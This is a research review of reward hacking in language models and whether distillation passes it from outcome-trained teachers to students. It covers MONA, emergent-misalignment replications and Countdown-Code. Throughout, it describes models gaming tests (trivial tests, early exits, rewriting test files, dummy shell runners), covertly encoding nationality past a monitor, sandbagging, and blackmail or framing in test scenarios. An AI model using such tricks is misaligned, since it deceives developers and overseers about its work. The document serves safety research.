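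After about 300 to 400 training steps, both agents began to write better code. One problem asked for a function that capitalises the first and last letters of every word in a string. The ordinary agent was already testing its function only on single words or an empty string, while the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested its code only on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on returning a constant. It ended with a higher training reward than the MONA agent but did worse on the held-out tests.

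Gemini already solved problems like these well, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer. They report that ordinary training produced the hack even without this instruction, although in that case the MONA agent learned nothing new. Both agents could also have cheated in a single step by writing code that listed the expected answers.

In the second experiment, which tested for hidden reasoning, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that using the applicant's nationality would raise the score, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. In all five runs, the ordinary agent evaded the monitor. It scored higher than an agent without that information could, and the monitor almost never flagged its summaries. When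 the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without the information, and the same change did not affect its performance.

The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still passed the information on covertly. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Early in training, the covert information also influenced a copy of the model that hadn't had this training. Later the agent found a better strategy that depended on coordination between its two steps.

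In the third experiment, an agent moves around a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera pointed at the hole. Each box pushed into the hole earns a point, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but if it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both and earn two points. The researchers computed the best behaviour for different planning horizons. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did not learn to block the camera. Blocking the camera became more common as the horizon grew.

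They got the same contrast when they trained small neural networks, averaging ten runs of each method. MONA also corrected a network that blocked the camera every time at the start of training. However, the approval in these runs came from a policy that already behaved as the designers wanted, and no real overseer could supply such approval. Adding noise to the approval made the agent less competent, and it then needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the basic contrast using data the original team had released. Ordinary agents hacked 91.5% of the time, and MONA agents with ideal approval never did.

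In both language-model experiments, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received identical rewards for each step. The ordinary agent still hacked its reward, even though its tests were graded and its summaries monitored. The only difference was that ordinary training let the reward for the last step reinforce the steps before it. Scoring each step, as process supervision does, therefore did not prevent the problem. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, with a standard training algorithm, step scores teach an agent to follow a process that looks good and also gets a high result, which can make a bad process harder to detect.

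MONA's protection failed when approval depended on the episode's outcome, and MONA gives up some measured reward by design. Outcome training also doesn't always teach agents the exploit. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried colluding, for instance by telling each other their price limits, and earned more when they did, but they always returned to competitive bidding. The researchers suspect a fault in the training set-up.

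### Does learned cheating spread?

A teacher model that has become hostile or deceptive in general would be far worse than one that only writes trivial tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. This is an instance of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. Outsiders could not check the result directly because they had neither the models nor the environments.

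Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, rebuilt the experiment with public materials. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports the results. The researchers trained two sizes of Olmo 3, a model family whose whole training process is public, and two sizes of GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. The tasks were programming-contest problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Each task had three loopholes: a program could exit before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or alter the file that reports the test results.

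In one setup, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news stories, that described them. All four models learned to cheat under most training settings in the first setup, but only the Olmo models did in the second.

The researchers then tested for misbehaviour outside programming. In some tests they asked the model questions about values and plans, and in two they put it in a scenario. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from adopting a monitor that detects misaligned AI. In the other, it could frame a human colleague for a compliance violation so that an investment firm would expand its AI trading. The table gives results for models that had learned to cheat. Its prompt rows come from the runs with the most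 misalignment.

| Model and setting | Tried to stop the monitor (%) | Framed the colleague (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 1 | 18 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 7 | 27 | 6.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 18 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Olmo 7B, documents (two runs) | 4 and 10 | 65 and 39 | 12.8 and 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, documents (two runs) | 9 and 15 | 25 and 15 | 6.3 and 5.7 |

The combined score also counts tests on which the models rarely or never misbehaved. In these runs, the rates on the question sets were at most 7.5%. Most of the effect comes from one scenario, on which two runs of the same model could differ by 26 points.

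The comparison with models that never cheated weakens the result further. When the researchers repeated the training with the loopholes closed, Olmo 7B still drifted slightly towards misalignment. Olmo 32B did score clearly worse after learning to cheat, but the documents alone had already raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. With the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B hardly got worse.

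When Golechha and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the original model, the models still cheated, but their written reasoning often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. They saw this in only a few runs and are cautious about the cause, but this side finding matters for anyone who trains a student on such a model's reasoning.

Later in 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov removed the hints and the documents in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on a varied set of coding environments with loopholes, and the models found a great many of them. When asked for a compression algorithm, a model would write the uncompressed data to a file, return a short string in its place, and have the decompressor read the file. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs shell commands with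 a dummy that always reports success. It usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first, but Kimi never announced that it was going to cheat.

The cheating carried over to some new tasks, including a chess game against a strong program, but broad misalignment did not appear. The rate of misaligned answers stayed around 1% on questions designed to reveal emergent misalignment. It was close to zero on the tests from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor scenario, as it had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke broad misalignment by telling the model mid-training that cheating was unsafe, unacceptable and a sign of a misaligned model. The model cheated less for a short while, then resumed, and its scores on the misalignment tests hardly changed.

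They consider several explanations. The models might be immune to broad misalignment, but both developed it after fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour. The training might have been too weak, although GPT-OSS had learned to cheat. Varied environments might teach a model separate tricks, while a few loopholes that always work might teach it to regard itself as a cheat. Golechha and colleagues had guessed the reverse, that a wide variety of loopholes would force a model to learn something general and so make misalignment worse. Finally, documents about reward hacking might prime a model to connect cheating with a bad character. This can't fully explain the results, since Anthropic and the UK institute both saw some misalignment with a prompt and no documents, though a prompt may have a similar effect.

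*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides evidence on this last idea. Working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with wrong test cases, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described the loopholes. They trained five models for each condition and used a version without loopholes as a control. Here the cheating did spread, as misalignment rose when models learned to cheat and did not rise in models that never learned.

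They then repeated the training with a sentence in the prompt saying that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. So whether learning to cheat leads to broader misalignment seems to depend partly on how the model interprets cheating, not only on the reward. The evidence was less clear in the UK institute's runs, where similar prompts sometimes coincided with more misalignment on the two scenarios.

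Changing how a model interprets cheating is also harder than it seems. Jose and Stastny trained another set of models on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. These models described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. After reinforcement learning, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents.

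The choice of model probably explains part of the disagreement between the studies. A commenter on the work of Yudelson and Ivanov suggested that models not yet trained to reason at length are more prone to emergent misalignment. The results for Llama and the weak effect in GPT-OSS fit this suggestion, but nobody has tested it directly. Another commenter knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment by teaching reward hacking. If there are many such failures, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

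### Exploits, reward-seeking and long-range goals

A model trained on outcomes could learn any of three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven. It could learn an exploit, a specific trick such as ending a program before the tests run. It could learn a general habit of seeking reward, working out what its grader wants in any task and doing that. Or it could acquire a long-term goal that extends beyond the current task, and seek good scores only as a means to that goal.

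The evidence that optimising for outcomes teaches exploits is strong. Models from five families learned them in the experiments above, and the MONA experiments show that whether a model learned them depended on how the reward reached its actions. Still, the researchers built all of these environments to contain a loophole, and in several they told the model where it was. Exploits may be much rarer in a company's ordinary training. OpenAI examined part of the reinforcement learning behind its o3 model and found very little successful reward hacking.

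A habit of seeking reward is harder to detect, because a model can know a trick without ever thinking about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a test for it. They take two copies of a model and train each on invented documents. One copy learns that the grader rewards some feature $f$, such as a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the developer wants the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is how much more often the first copy uses the feature:

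$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G$ stands for what the grader rewards and $D$ for what the developer wants. If the first copy uses the compact form 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour.

In checkpoints of o3 taken before any safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps stayed small when the documents set the developer against the user, or either of them against a made-up regulation. A test of honesty showed the same pattern. In it, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. Whether a late checkpoint kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finished work. An early checkpoint was much less sensitive to this belief.

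Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, one based on GPT-OSS 120B and one on Kimi K2.5. These are probably the models from the study without hints. On the loop-writing test, the average gap for GPT-OSS rose from 33 points before the training to 86 after it, while Kimi's changed far less.

That seems to conflict with the conclusion of Yudelson and Ivanov, who found only a slight general drive to seek reward. In their maze task, the model could have found and exploited the file containing the reward function, but it seldom looked for it. In other new tasks, it tried the first trick it came up with and then stopped. The two results may be compatible, since the test by Højmark and colleagues gives the model documents describing what the grader rewards, whereas in the maze the model had to find this out. A model could readily follow a grader's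 preferences when they are provided and still make little effort to discover them. The evidence for reward-seeking is therefore moderate, and it comes mainly from one new method, applied to one company's training run and two models deliberately trained to cheat.

There is very little evidence that optimising for outcomes teaches long-range goals. In its study of o3, OpenAI found that the model reasoned more and more during reinforcement learning about how its work would be scored or watched. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which it remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many of these tests, its rate of misaligned actions either rose during training or stayed similarly high, but the researchers never saw it adopt a malicious persona, and they could not tell from its reasoning why it took these actions.

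A model that wants a high score for its own sake would write much the same things as a model that wants one to protect some further aim, and the grader gap does not distinguish them either. In a 2026 discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the people who had examined o3 objected to the common and more reassuring view that the model only sought reward within each task, and thought the right conclusion was "we can't tell what it is".

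The closest thing to a long-range goal in these studies appears in a test where o3 learns that scoring well will stop its developers from deploying it. The released model deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, which OpenAI thinks was at least partly due to concern about deployment or restrictions on its abilities. The rate was only 1.7% at the end of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI studied, so most of the increase came in later stages of training.

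## Why imitation was thought safe, and what an outcome-trained source changes

The models in these experiments learned their tricks from rewards, but a student that copies another model's text receives none. Several researchers have argued that learning by copying is safe, or at least much safer than learning from results, but their arguments depend on people having written the text.

### People as the target

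Karnofsky worked through the idea with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) describes a deliberately simple training plan. A developer scales GPT-3 up about a thousandfold and trains it to predict text until it has the raw ability to do a top alignment researcher's work. The developer then uses about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to train it for a single task, acting exactly as one particular researcher, Alice, would.

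Both men thought a fully faithful imitation of Alice should be safe. Alice has some appetite for resources and influence, as people do, but she reliably avoids obviously terrible acts such as releasing a bioweapon. They disagreed about whether training would produce an imitation that faithful. Soares was about 85% confident that a model able to do the research would be dangerous.

Soares reasoned that human text is full of people removing obstacles and keeping their options open, patterns that help a model predict almost anyone. Restraint is harder to learn, because in ordinary situations many motives produce it. Alice doesn't kill strangers for their money, but a sensible person who wanted to turn the world into paperclips wouldn't either, because murder would do little to achieve that goal. A model could predict Alice equally well using either motive until it reached a situation that nobody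 in its training text had faced. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely. He suspected that a realistic amount of training could teach a model to avoid egregious acts, and that useful research requires less reflection on one's goals than Soares supposed.

Byrnes mostly took Karnofsky's side. His main reason, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, is that the plan relies on 99.999…% imitation of human text and very little reinforcement learning. He would expect such a model to plan ahead only when both the means and the ends are typical of humans, and a coup against humanity is not. He doesn't credit process supervision for this, and thinks it works against it if a model thinks at length between the steps that people review. He also doubts that imitation alone could produce world-changing AI. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), his main concern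 is still future systems that would differ systematically from today's language models.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues further that no human has gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, so an advanced model, which presumably imitates people well, would be unlikely to do this. One commenter replied that nobody has data on what a person would do after suddenly gaining that much power, so a good imitator might still do it.

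Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments that some part of an imitator could hijack it. One came from David Krueger, who worried in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a model copying people's decisions would learn a slightly wrong version of how people plan. For example, a person might plan only a limited distance ahead, and the model might learn to plan without a limit. Cohen and Hutter answer that no person has ever planned optimally in the sense of taking over the world just to be sure. They add that people can't generally recognise optimal plans, so it is unclear how anyone could build a dataset of them.

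Outcome training weakens that last answer. A developer who can't recognise an optimal plan can still run a checker, collect whatever scores highest and train a student on it. Krueger had also noted that his worry applied to any source that plans over a long horizon, and that a human is only one example.

Other answers hold up better. One of the six arguments is that a scheming subroutine inside the imitator could behave well during training to protect itself. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator would also need a part that works out what a person would do. The subroutine could only approve that part's output, so training would tend to replace the subroutine with something more useful. This reply applies equally to a student that copies a harmless model, but it fails if the teacher itself schemes, because representing the scheming would then improve the student's predictions.

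The case for imitation therefore assumes that the source is safe and that training produces a model that behaves much like it. Changing the source from people to an outcome-trained model mostly weakens the first assumption. No existing teacher has taken over the world, so a student indistinguishable from DeepSeek-R1 presumably wouldn't either. But one model's short record offers little assurance about the next teacher.

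*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. Developers therefore have an obvious reason to change the source.

### Christiano on a ban on reinforcement learning

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano argued that agents built out of language models are an unusually safe route to powerful AI. Such an agent takes steps that a person would rate highly, so it uses the model's predictions of what humans would do at every step. He thought these agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. The experiments described above seem to count against that forecast, although he was describing agents that rely more on readable steps than on training the whole system for results.

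A commenter asked whether it would be safer to use only written reasoning and task decomposition, without reinforcement learning. Christiano wanted to use both to improve performance, and then distil the improved behaviour back into the model. He could have used imitation for the distillation, but he thought it impaired performance and produced artefacts. He preferred process-based reinforcement learning, which he considered about as safe as imitation. He guessed that using it would reduce by perhaps 30% the chance that the whole approach would be hopelessly uncompetitive. He had heard various arguments that reinforcement learning would be less safe at this stage, but none had persuaded him.

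The commenter favoured laws against reinforcement learning above some level of capability. Christiano doubted that "no RL" would be an effective rule, because a developer could follow it and still get reward hacking. The developer could search for plans that a learned model predicts will score well, or use expert iteration, in which a model makes many attempts and is then trained to imitate the successful ones. Preventing these methods would require close monitoring of every use of AI, not only training runs. He thought a limit on model size would be much easier to enforce.

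The commenter called Christiano's position defensible if training was myopic enough, but ranked the risks differently. The commenter thought that switching the objective from imitation to seeking approval was more likely to cause problems than making the imitators bigger, though they didn't expect problems from either.

In another discussion, Christiano gave a reason to think imitation is safer than training on human feedback. An imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't, whereas a model trained to maximize reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it. This is a good reason to prefer imitation when the demonstrator is a person, but if the demonstrator is a model that has already been optimized for reward over thousands of training steps, the student also learns to copy the creative and harmful methods that model found.

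### How a reward reaches a student that never receives it

A short derivation shows how much of the teacher's reward ends up in the student. Let $\pi_0$ be the model before reinforcement learning, which learned mostly from human text, and let $R(y)$ be the reward for a piece of text $y$. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

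where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from $\pi_0$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

$$\pi_T(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write out the KL divergence and collect the terms:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)} = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

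The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies match, so $J$ is highest at $\pi = \pi_T$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the result to training on rewards that a program can verify, which is how most reasoning models learn.

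Now let a student imitate this teacher. With enough samples, imitation training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$, where $\pi_S$ is the student, and the minimum is at $\pi_S = \pi_T$. A perfect student therefore satisfies

$$\log \frac{\pi_S(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \frac{R(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

Nobody computed $R$ for anything this student wrote, but the student's probabilities still encode $R$ up to an additive constant. Anyone who knew $\beta$ and had both $\pi_S$ and $\pi_0$ could work out how much more the teacher's trainers rewarded one text than another.

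Suppose a coding task is too hard to solve honestly, but a program can pass by exiting before the tests run. The original model tries this exploit 1% of the time. The exploit earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Reinforcement learning multiplies the weight of the exploit by $e^{1/0.2} = e^5$, or about 148, and leaves the weight of honest attempts unchanged. The exploit then has a weight of 1.48 and honest attempts have a weight of 0.99, so the teacher uses the exploit in 1.48/2.47, or about 60%, of its attempts.

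Before training a student, the developer runs a filter that removes 95% of the exploits and none of the honest attempts. Out of 100 attempts, 3 exploits and 40 honest attempts remain. The exploit now makes up about 7% of the data, seven times its original rate, and a student that imitates the data perfectly will use it just as often.

How well a filter works depends heavily on how hard the teacher's training pushed:

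| KL penalty $\beta$ | Teacher's exploit rate | Rate after removing 95% of exploits | Share of exploits the filter must remove to get back to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.4% | 86.5% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 7.0% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 91.8% | 99.995% |

The filter leaves the data with fewer exploits than the original model's own output when outcome-based selection is weakest, but it hardly helps when selection is strongest. To undo the selection completely, a filter can let through at most a fraction $e^{-1/\beta}$ of the exploits.

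The example is harsh because honest attempts never succeed in it. If half of them also earned the full reward, the teacher would use the exploit only about 2% of the time, because training would make successful honest solutions more likely by the same factor as the exploit. The danger is greatest on problems that a model can pass only by cheating. Jose and Stastny designed their coding problems to be like this, and the UK AI Security Institute used similar ones by choosing problems that a strong model rarely solved.

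Filtering attempts only by their results makes this worse on such problems. In the example, every honest attempt fails the tests and every exploit passes, so the filtered dataset contains only exploits. This would happen even if the attempts came from the original model, without any reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues treat this kind of filtering as another way to sample from a policy updated by a reward, which supports Christiano's point about expert iteration.

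The formula also implies that some of the safety of human text survives light training on outcomes. Among texts with equal rewards, the teacher keeps the relative probabilities of $\pi_0$, so its choices among them remain as human as before. And no text can become more than $e^{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.2, this limit is 148. If the original model would produce some catastrophic plan once in a trillion attempts, the teacher would produce it at most once in about seven billion.

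It doesn't hold under strong training. At DeepSeek's penalty of 0.001, the limit is $e^{1000}$, which rules out nothing in practice. Even a meaningful penalty may fail with a more capable agent. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove that a penalty tying an agent to a model that predicts a trusted person, rather than to the person, does not reliably control an advanced agent. Today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but they found some evidence that the result matters in practice in a language model they trained by reinforcement learning.

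### Direct and inherited dependence

The small models that learned from R1 depend on outcomes only indirectly, through R1. Their own successes and failures never changed their training, but if R1's trainers had used a stricter checker, the small models would have copied different text.

Human text has inherited dependence too, since people learn from results and textbooks keep the methods that worked. But Byrnes's argument is about the range of means and ends that people use, and nobody defended human text on the grounds that results had never influenced it. Results shaped that range over whole lives, alongside other people's disapproval and much else. A checker that tests only the final answer applies the same narrow pressure millions of times.

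The distinction has a different effect on each of the four reasons to expect safety. One is the hope that training never rewards gaming the results, which still holds for what the student does itself. If the student stumbles on a new exploit while copying, nothing reinforces it, so the cycle of growing boldness that worried Byrnes can't start in the student. But training did reward the teacher's exploits, and the student starts with those. A developer can also restart the cycle by making the student the next teacher and again keeping only its successful attempts, because the student's results then determine what the next generation learns. Expert iteration does this with a single model, whose results directly determine what it learns next.

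There is less reason to expect that a model will learn only plans its overseer understands. When an overseer has to approve a step in advance, the system has an incentive to explain it. But the formula doesn't favour an explanation over an unexplained trick with the same reward, and imitation copies both in the proportions the teacher produces them. Imitation does have the practical advantage that the traces exist before training starts, so people can read them and remove some, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new text as it changes.

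Limits on hidden computation seem, in theory, a better reason to think imitation is safe. An imitation-trained student gets a target for every token, the smallest step a language model can take, and the student may be far smaller than its teacher. However, those targets come from a large network that nobody can interpret. In Karnofsky's summary of his view, Soares warned that the less closely a model has to follow the details of human behaviour, the more its training resembles trial and error on outcomes, because the model can reach human-looking results by very alien steps. R1-Zero had to match only the final answers and a format, so a student that copies such a model word for word closely imitates a model that was free to depart from human behaviour.

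Training on an outcome-trained teacher most weakens the hope of avoiding long-range goals, since that hope relied on human-typical means and ends. Byrnes's argument mostly holds if the rewards moved the teacher only a little from human text, and it weakens as that distance grows, until very little of it is left. His proportions are also misleading for such a student unless they include the reinforcement learning that went into the teacher. Counting only the student's own training gives 100% imitation and 0% reinforcement learning, which looks even safer than the plan he and Karnofsky discussed.

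### Where real students depart from the formula

Real teachers don't reach the optimum the formula describes. Developers stop training early, and the algorithm explores only the texts the model happens to write, so a teacher may never find an exploit that would be common at the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training at a chosen distance from the original model. The numbers in the table therefore show the direction of the pressure and how steeply it can grow, but they don't predict any actual model's behaviour.

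Some developers also replace the reference policy during training, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps. If each round reached its optimum, the rewards would add up in the exponent, and two rounds at a $\beta$ of 0.2 would have the same effect as one round at 0.1. In the example, the second round would raise the exploit rate from 60% to 99.6%. Without a penalty, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, the objective does not depend on the original model. The optimal policies then put all their probability on the highest-scoring texts, and there is no longer a limit on how much a text's probability can rise.

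The student also introduces errors of its own. It may be unable to represent the ideal policy with any setting of its parameters, a problem Korbak and colleagues also raise for the teacher. A small student could copy the style of a trace without reproducing the trick in it, or it could learn a short, simple exploit more easily than the long, legitimate solutions around it.

The number of samples matters too. If 7% of the traces for a kind of task contain an exploit, a random sample of ten traces has a 48% chance of containing none, but a sample of fifty has only a 3% chance. A few hundred training examples could therefore include none of the teacher's rarer behaviors. A set of 600,000, like DeepSeek's, would probably contain many examples of even quite unusual ones.

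Finally, the student often starts from a different base model. DeepSeek's six students were built on other companies' models, so none began with R1's $\pi_0$. Perfect imitation would erase that difference, but limited training moves a student only part of the way from its own starting point toward the teacher. The formula doesn't predict what the student will do on tasks unlike anything in the traces. The student might fall back on its own base model's habits, or it might apply the teacher's tricks where the teacher never used them.

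## What students learn from the visible content of demonstrations

The closest test so far of what a student learns from an outcome-trained teacher uses an arithmetic game. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate solutions written by o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning. Although nobody told it to cheat, o4-mini occasionally did, and the cheating is visible in its solutions.

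### Fewer than 200 cheats

In Countdown, a player must use arithmetic to reach a target from a few given numbers, using every number once. Khalifa and colleagues turned this into a coding task with two files. One file gives the numbers and the target and leaves a blank for the answer, and the other tests the answer. The model returns both files and is rewarded if the returned test passes. It can solve the problem and fill in the blank, but it can also cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers can check every answer against the original problem, so they know which solutions are cheats.

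They collected about 16,000 traces from o4-mini, which occasionally rewrote the test when it couldn't find a solution. They then applied the usual outcome filter and kept the 15,599 traces whose returned test passed. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) were cheats, which the filter could not catch because the rewritten tests also passed.

For comparison, the researchers also trained eight small Qwen and Llama models directly with GRPO, without imitation. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. They then trained those six to imitate o4-mini's traces before applying the same reinforcement learning. Right after imitation, the models hardly ever cheated. Within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, cheating was spreading in most of them, and it peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of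 problems when it always wrote the most probable token, and on 85% when it sampled at random.

The training did not make every student cheat often. Llama 3.1 8B barely cheated after both stages, and the cheating rates of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that this is due to differences in how the companies had trained these models earlier, but they did not test this.

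In a further run, the researchers deleted the cheating traces, trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the rest, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the final model solved about 78% of problems honestly. The model trained with the cheating traces included nearly always cheated, so the difference came from those fewer than 200 traces rather than from imitation itself.

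The students also seem to have learned their method of cheating from the teacher. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. Given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and asked to make 57, it reached 175 and then changed the target to 175. On the same problem, Qwen2.5-7B gave up on the arithmetic and wrote that it could override the test suite to guarantee a pass. The two models differ in size as well as training, so size may explain some of the difference.

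It is less certain that o4-mini cheated because of its outcome training. Outcome training is the most likely cause, since other models have learned this kind of trick from rewards. But the prompt offered a reward only for a passing test, and a model trained only on human text might also rewrite a test in response. Khalifa and colleagues did not try a teacher that had never been through reinforcement learning.

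Models do not always need demonstrations to learn to cheat, either. The much larger models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained found many loopholes by themselves. But it can be surprisingly hard to get small models to cheat using rewards alone. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports failing to do so despite trying many variations, mostly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. o4-mini's traces probably gave the small students a trick they would seldom have tried on their own.

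### What a near-zero rate hides

Khalifa and colleagues describe the cheating rate after imitation as nearly zero. Ward, Hu and colleagues repeated the imitation stage on Qwen3-8B with the same code and data and measured a rate of 4.7% (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026). Of those 4.7 percentage points, 2.0 came from rewriting tests to pass trivially and 1.6 from removing the check that each number appears once.

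That is about four times the rate in the training data, probably because the student is worse at arithmetic. The teacher cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and a weaker model that has learned to do the same will cheat more often because it fails to find solutions more often.

Reinforcement learning can amplify cheating that starts in only a few per cent of attempts. Khalifa and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 4.7% chance of being a cheat, about a third of these groups contain at least one. If the other seven attempts fail, GRPO gives the single cheat an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1 for an honest solution to a problem that the model solves half the time. A model that cheats once in 100,000 attempts would produce a cheat in about one group out of 12,500, and training might end before cheating became common.

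By the same arithmetic, the reward favours cheating on problems that the student can't yet solve, which are also the ones on which it has learned to try. If all eight attempts at a problem pass, seven honestly and one by cheating, every advantage is zero and the student doesn't change.

A low rate of cheating after imitation is therefore fairly reassuring when a student's training ends there, as it did for the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. On this task, such a student would cheat a few times in a hundred. But the rate is a poor guide to how a student will behave after reinforcement learning, and many students go on to that stage, since imitating a stronger model is a common way to prepare for it. A developer could also easily miss the problem, because if a student cheats 1.2% of the time, a test of 100 attempts has about a 30% chance of finding no cheating.

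To find out how much contamination leads to cheating, Khalifa and colleagues built datasets of 2,000 traces each, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on each dataset. Cheating took longest to appear during reinforcement learning when the share was 5%. Llama 3.2 3B ended with a cheating rate of about 80% at every share. At 5%, Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. At 10% and 20%, both ended between 45% and 52%.

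Llama 3.2 3B had stayed below 20% after imitating the full dataset, which held nearly 190 cheats. It later cheated far more with the set of 2,000 examples, where the 5% that were cheats came to only 100. This suggests that the proportion of cheats matters more than the number. Earlier research on deliberately poisoned data, however, had found that a roughly fixed number of bad samples is enough, whatever the size of the dataset. Khalifa and colleagues think their smaller models may need a higher concentration. The full dataset also gave the model much more practice at honest arithmetic, which could account for part of the difference.

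Honest demonstrations seem to help. Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only about 19% of the time when it imitated data that was 95% honest before reinforcement learning. Imitating an outcome-trained teacher can apparently leave a student more honest than direct outcome training would, if few enough of the teacher's traces are cheats.

### Other coding tasks

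The researchers next tested three of the trained models on two standard sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. Each model could see up to three test cases per problem, with the rest hidden. A language model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether a solution relied on cheating, such as memorising the visible cases. Its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

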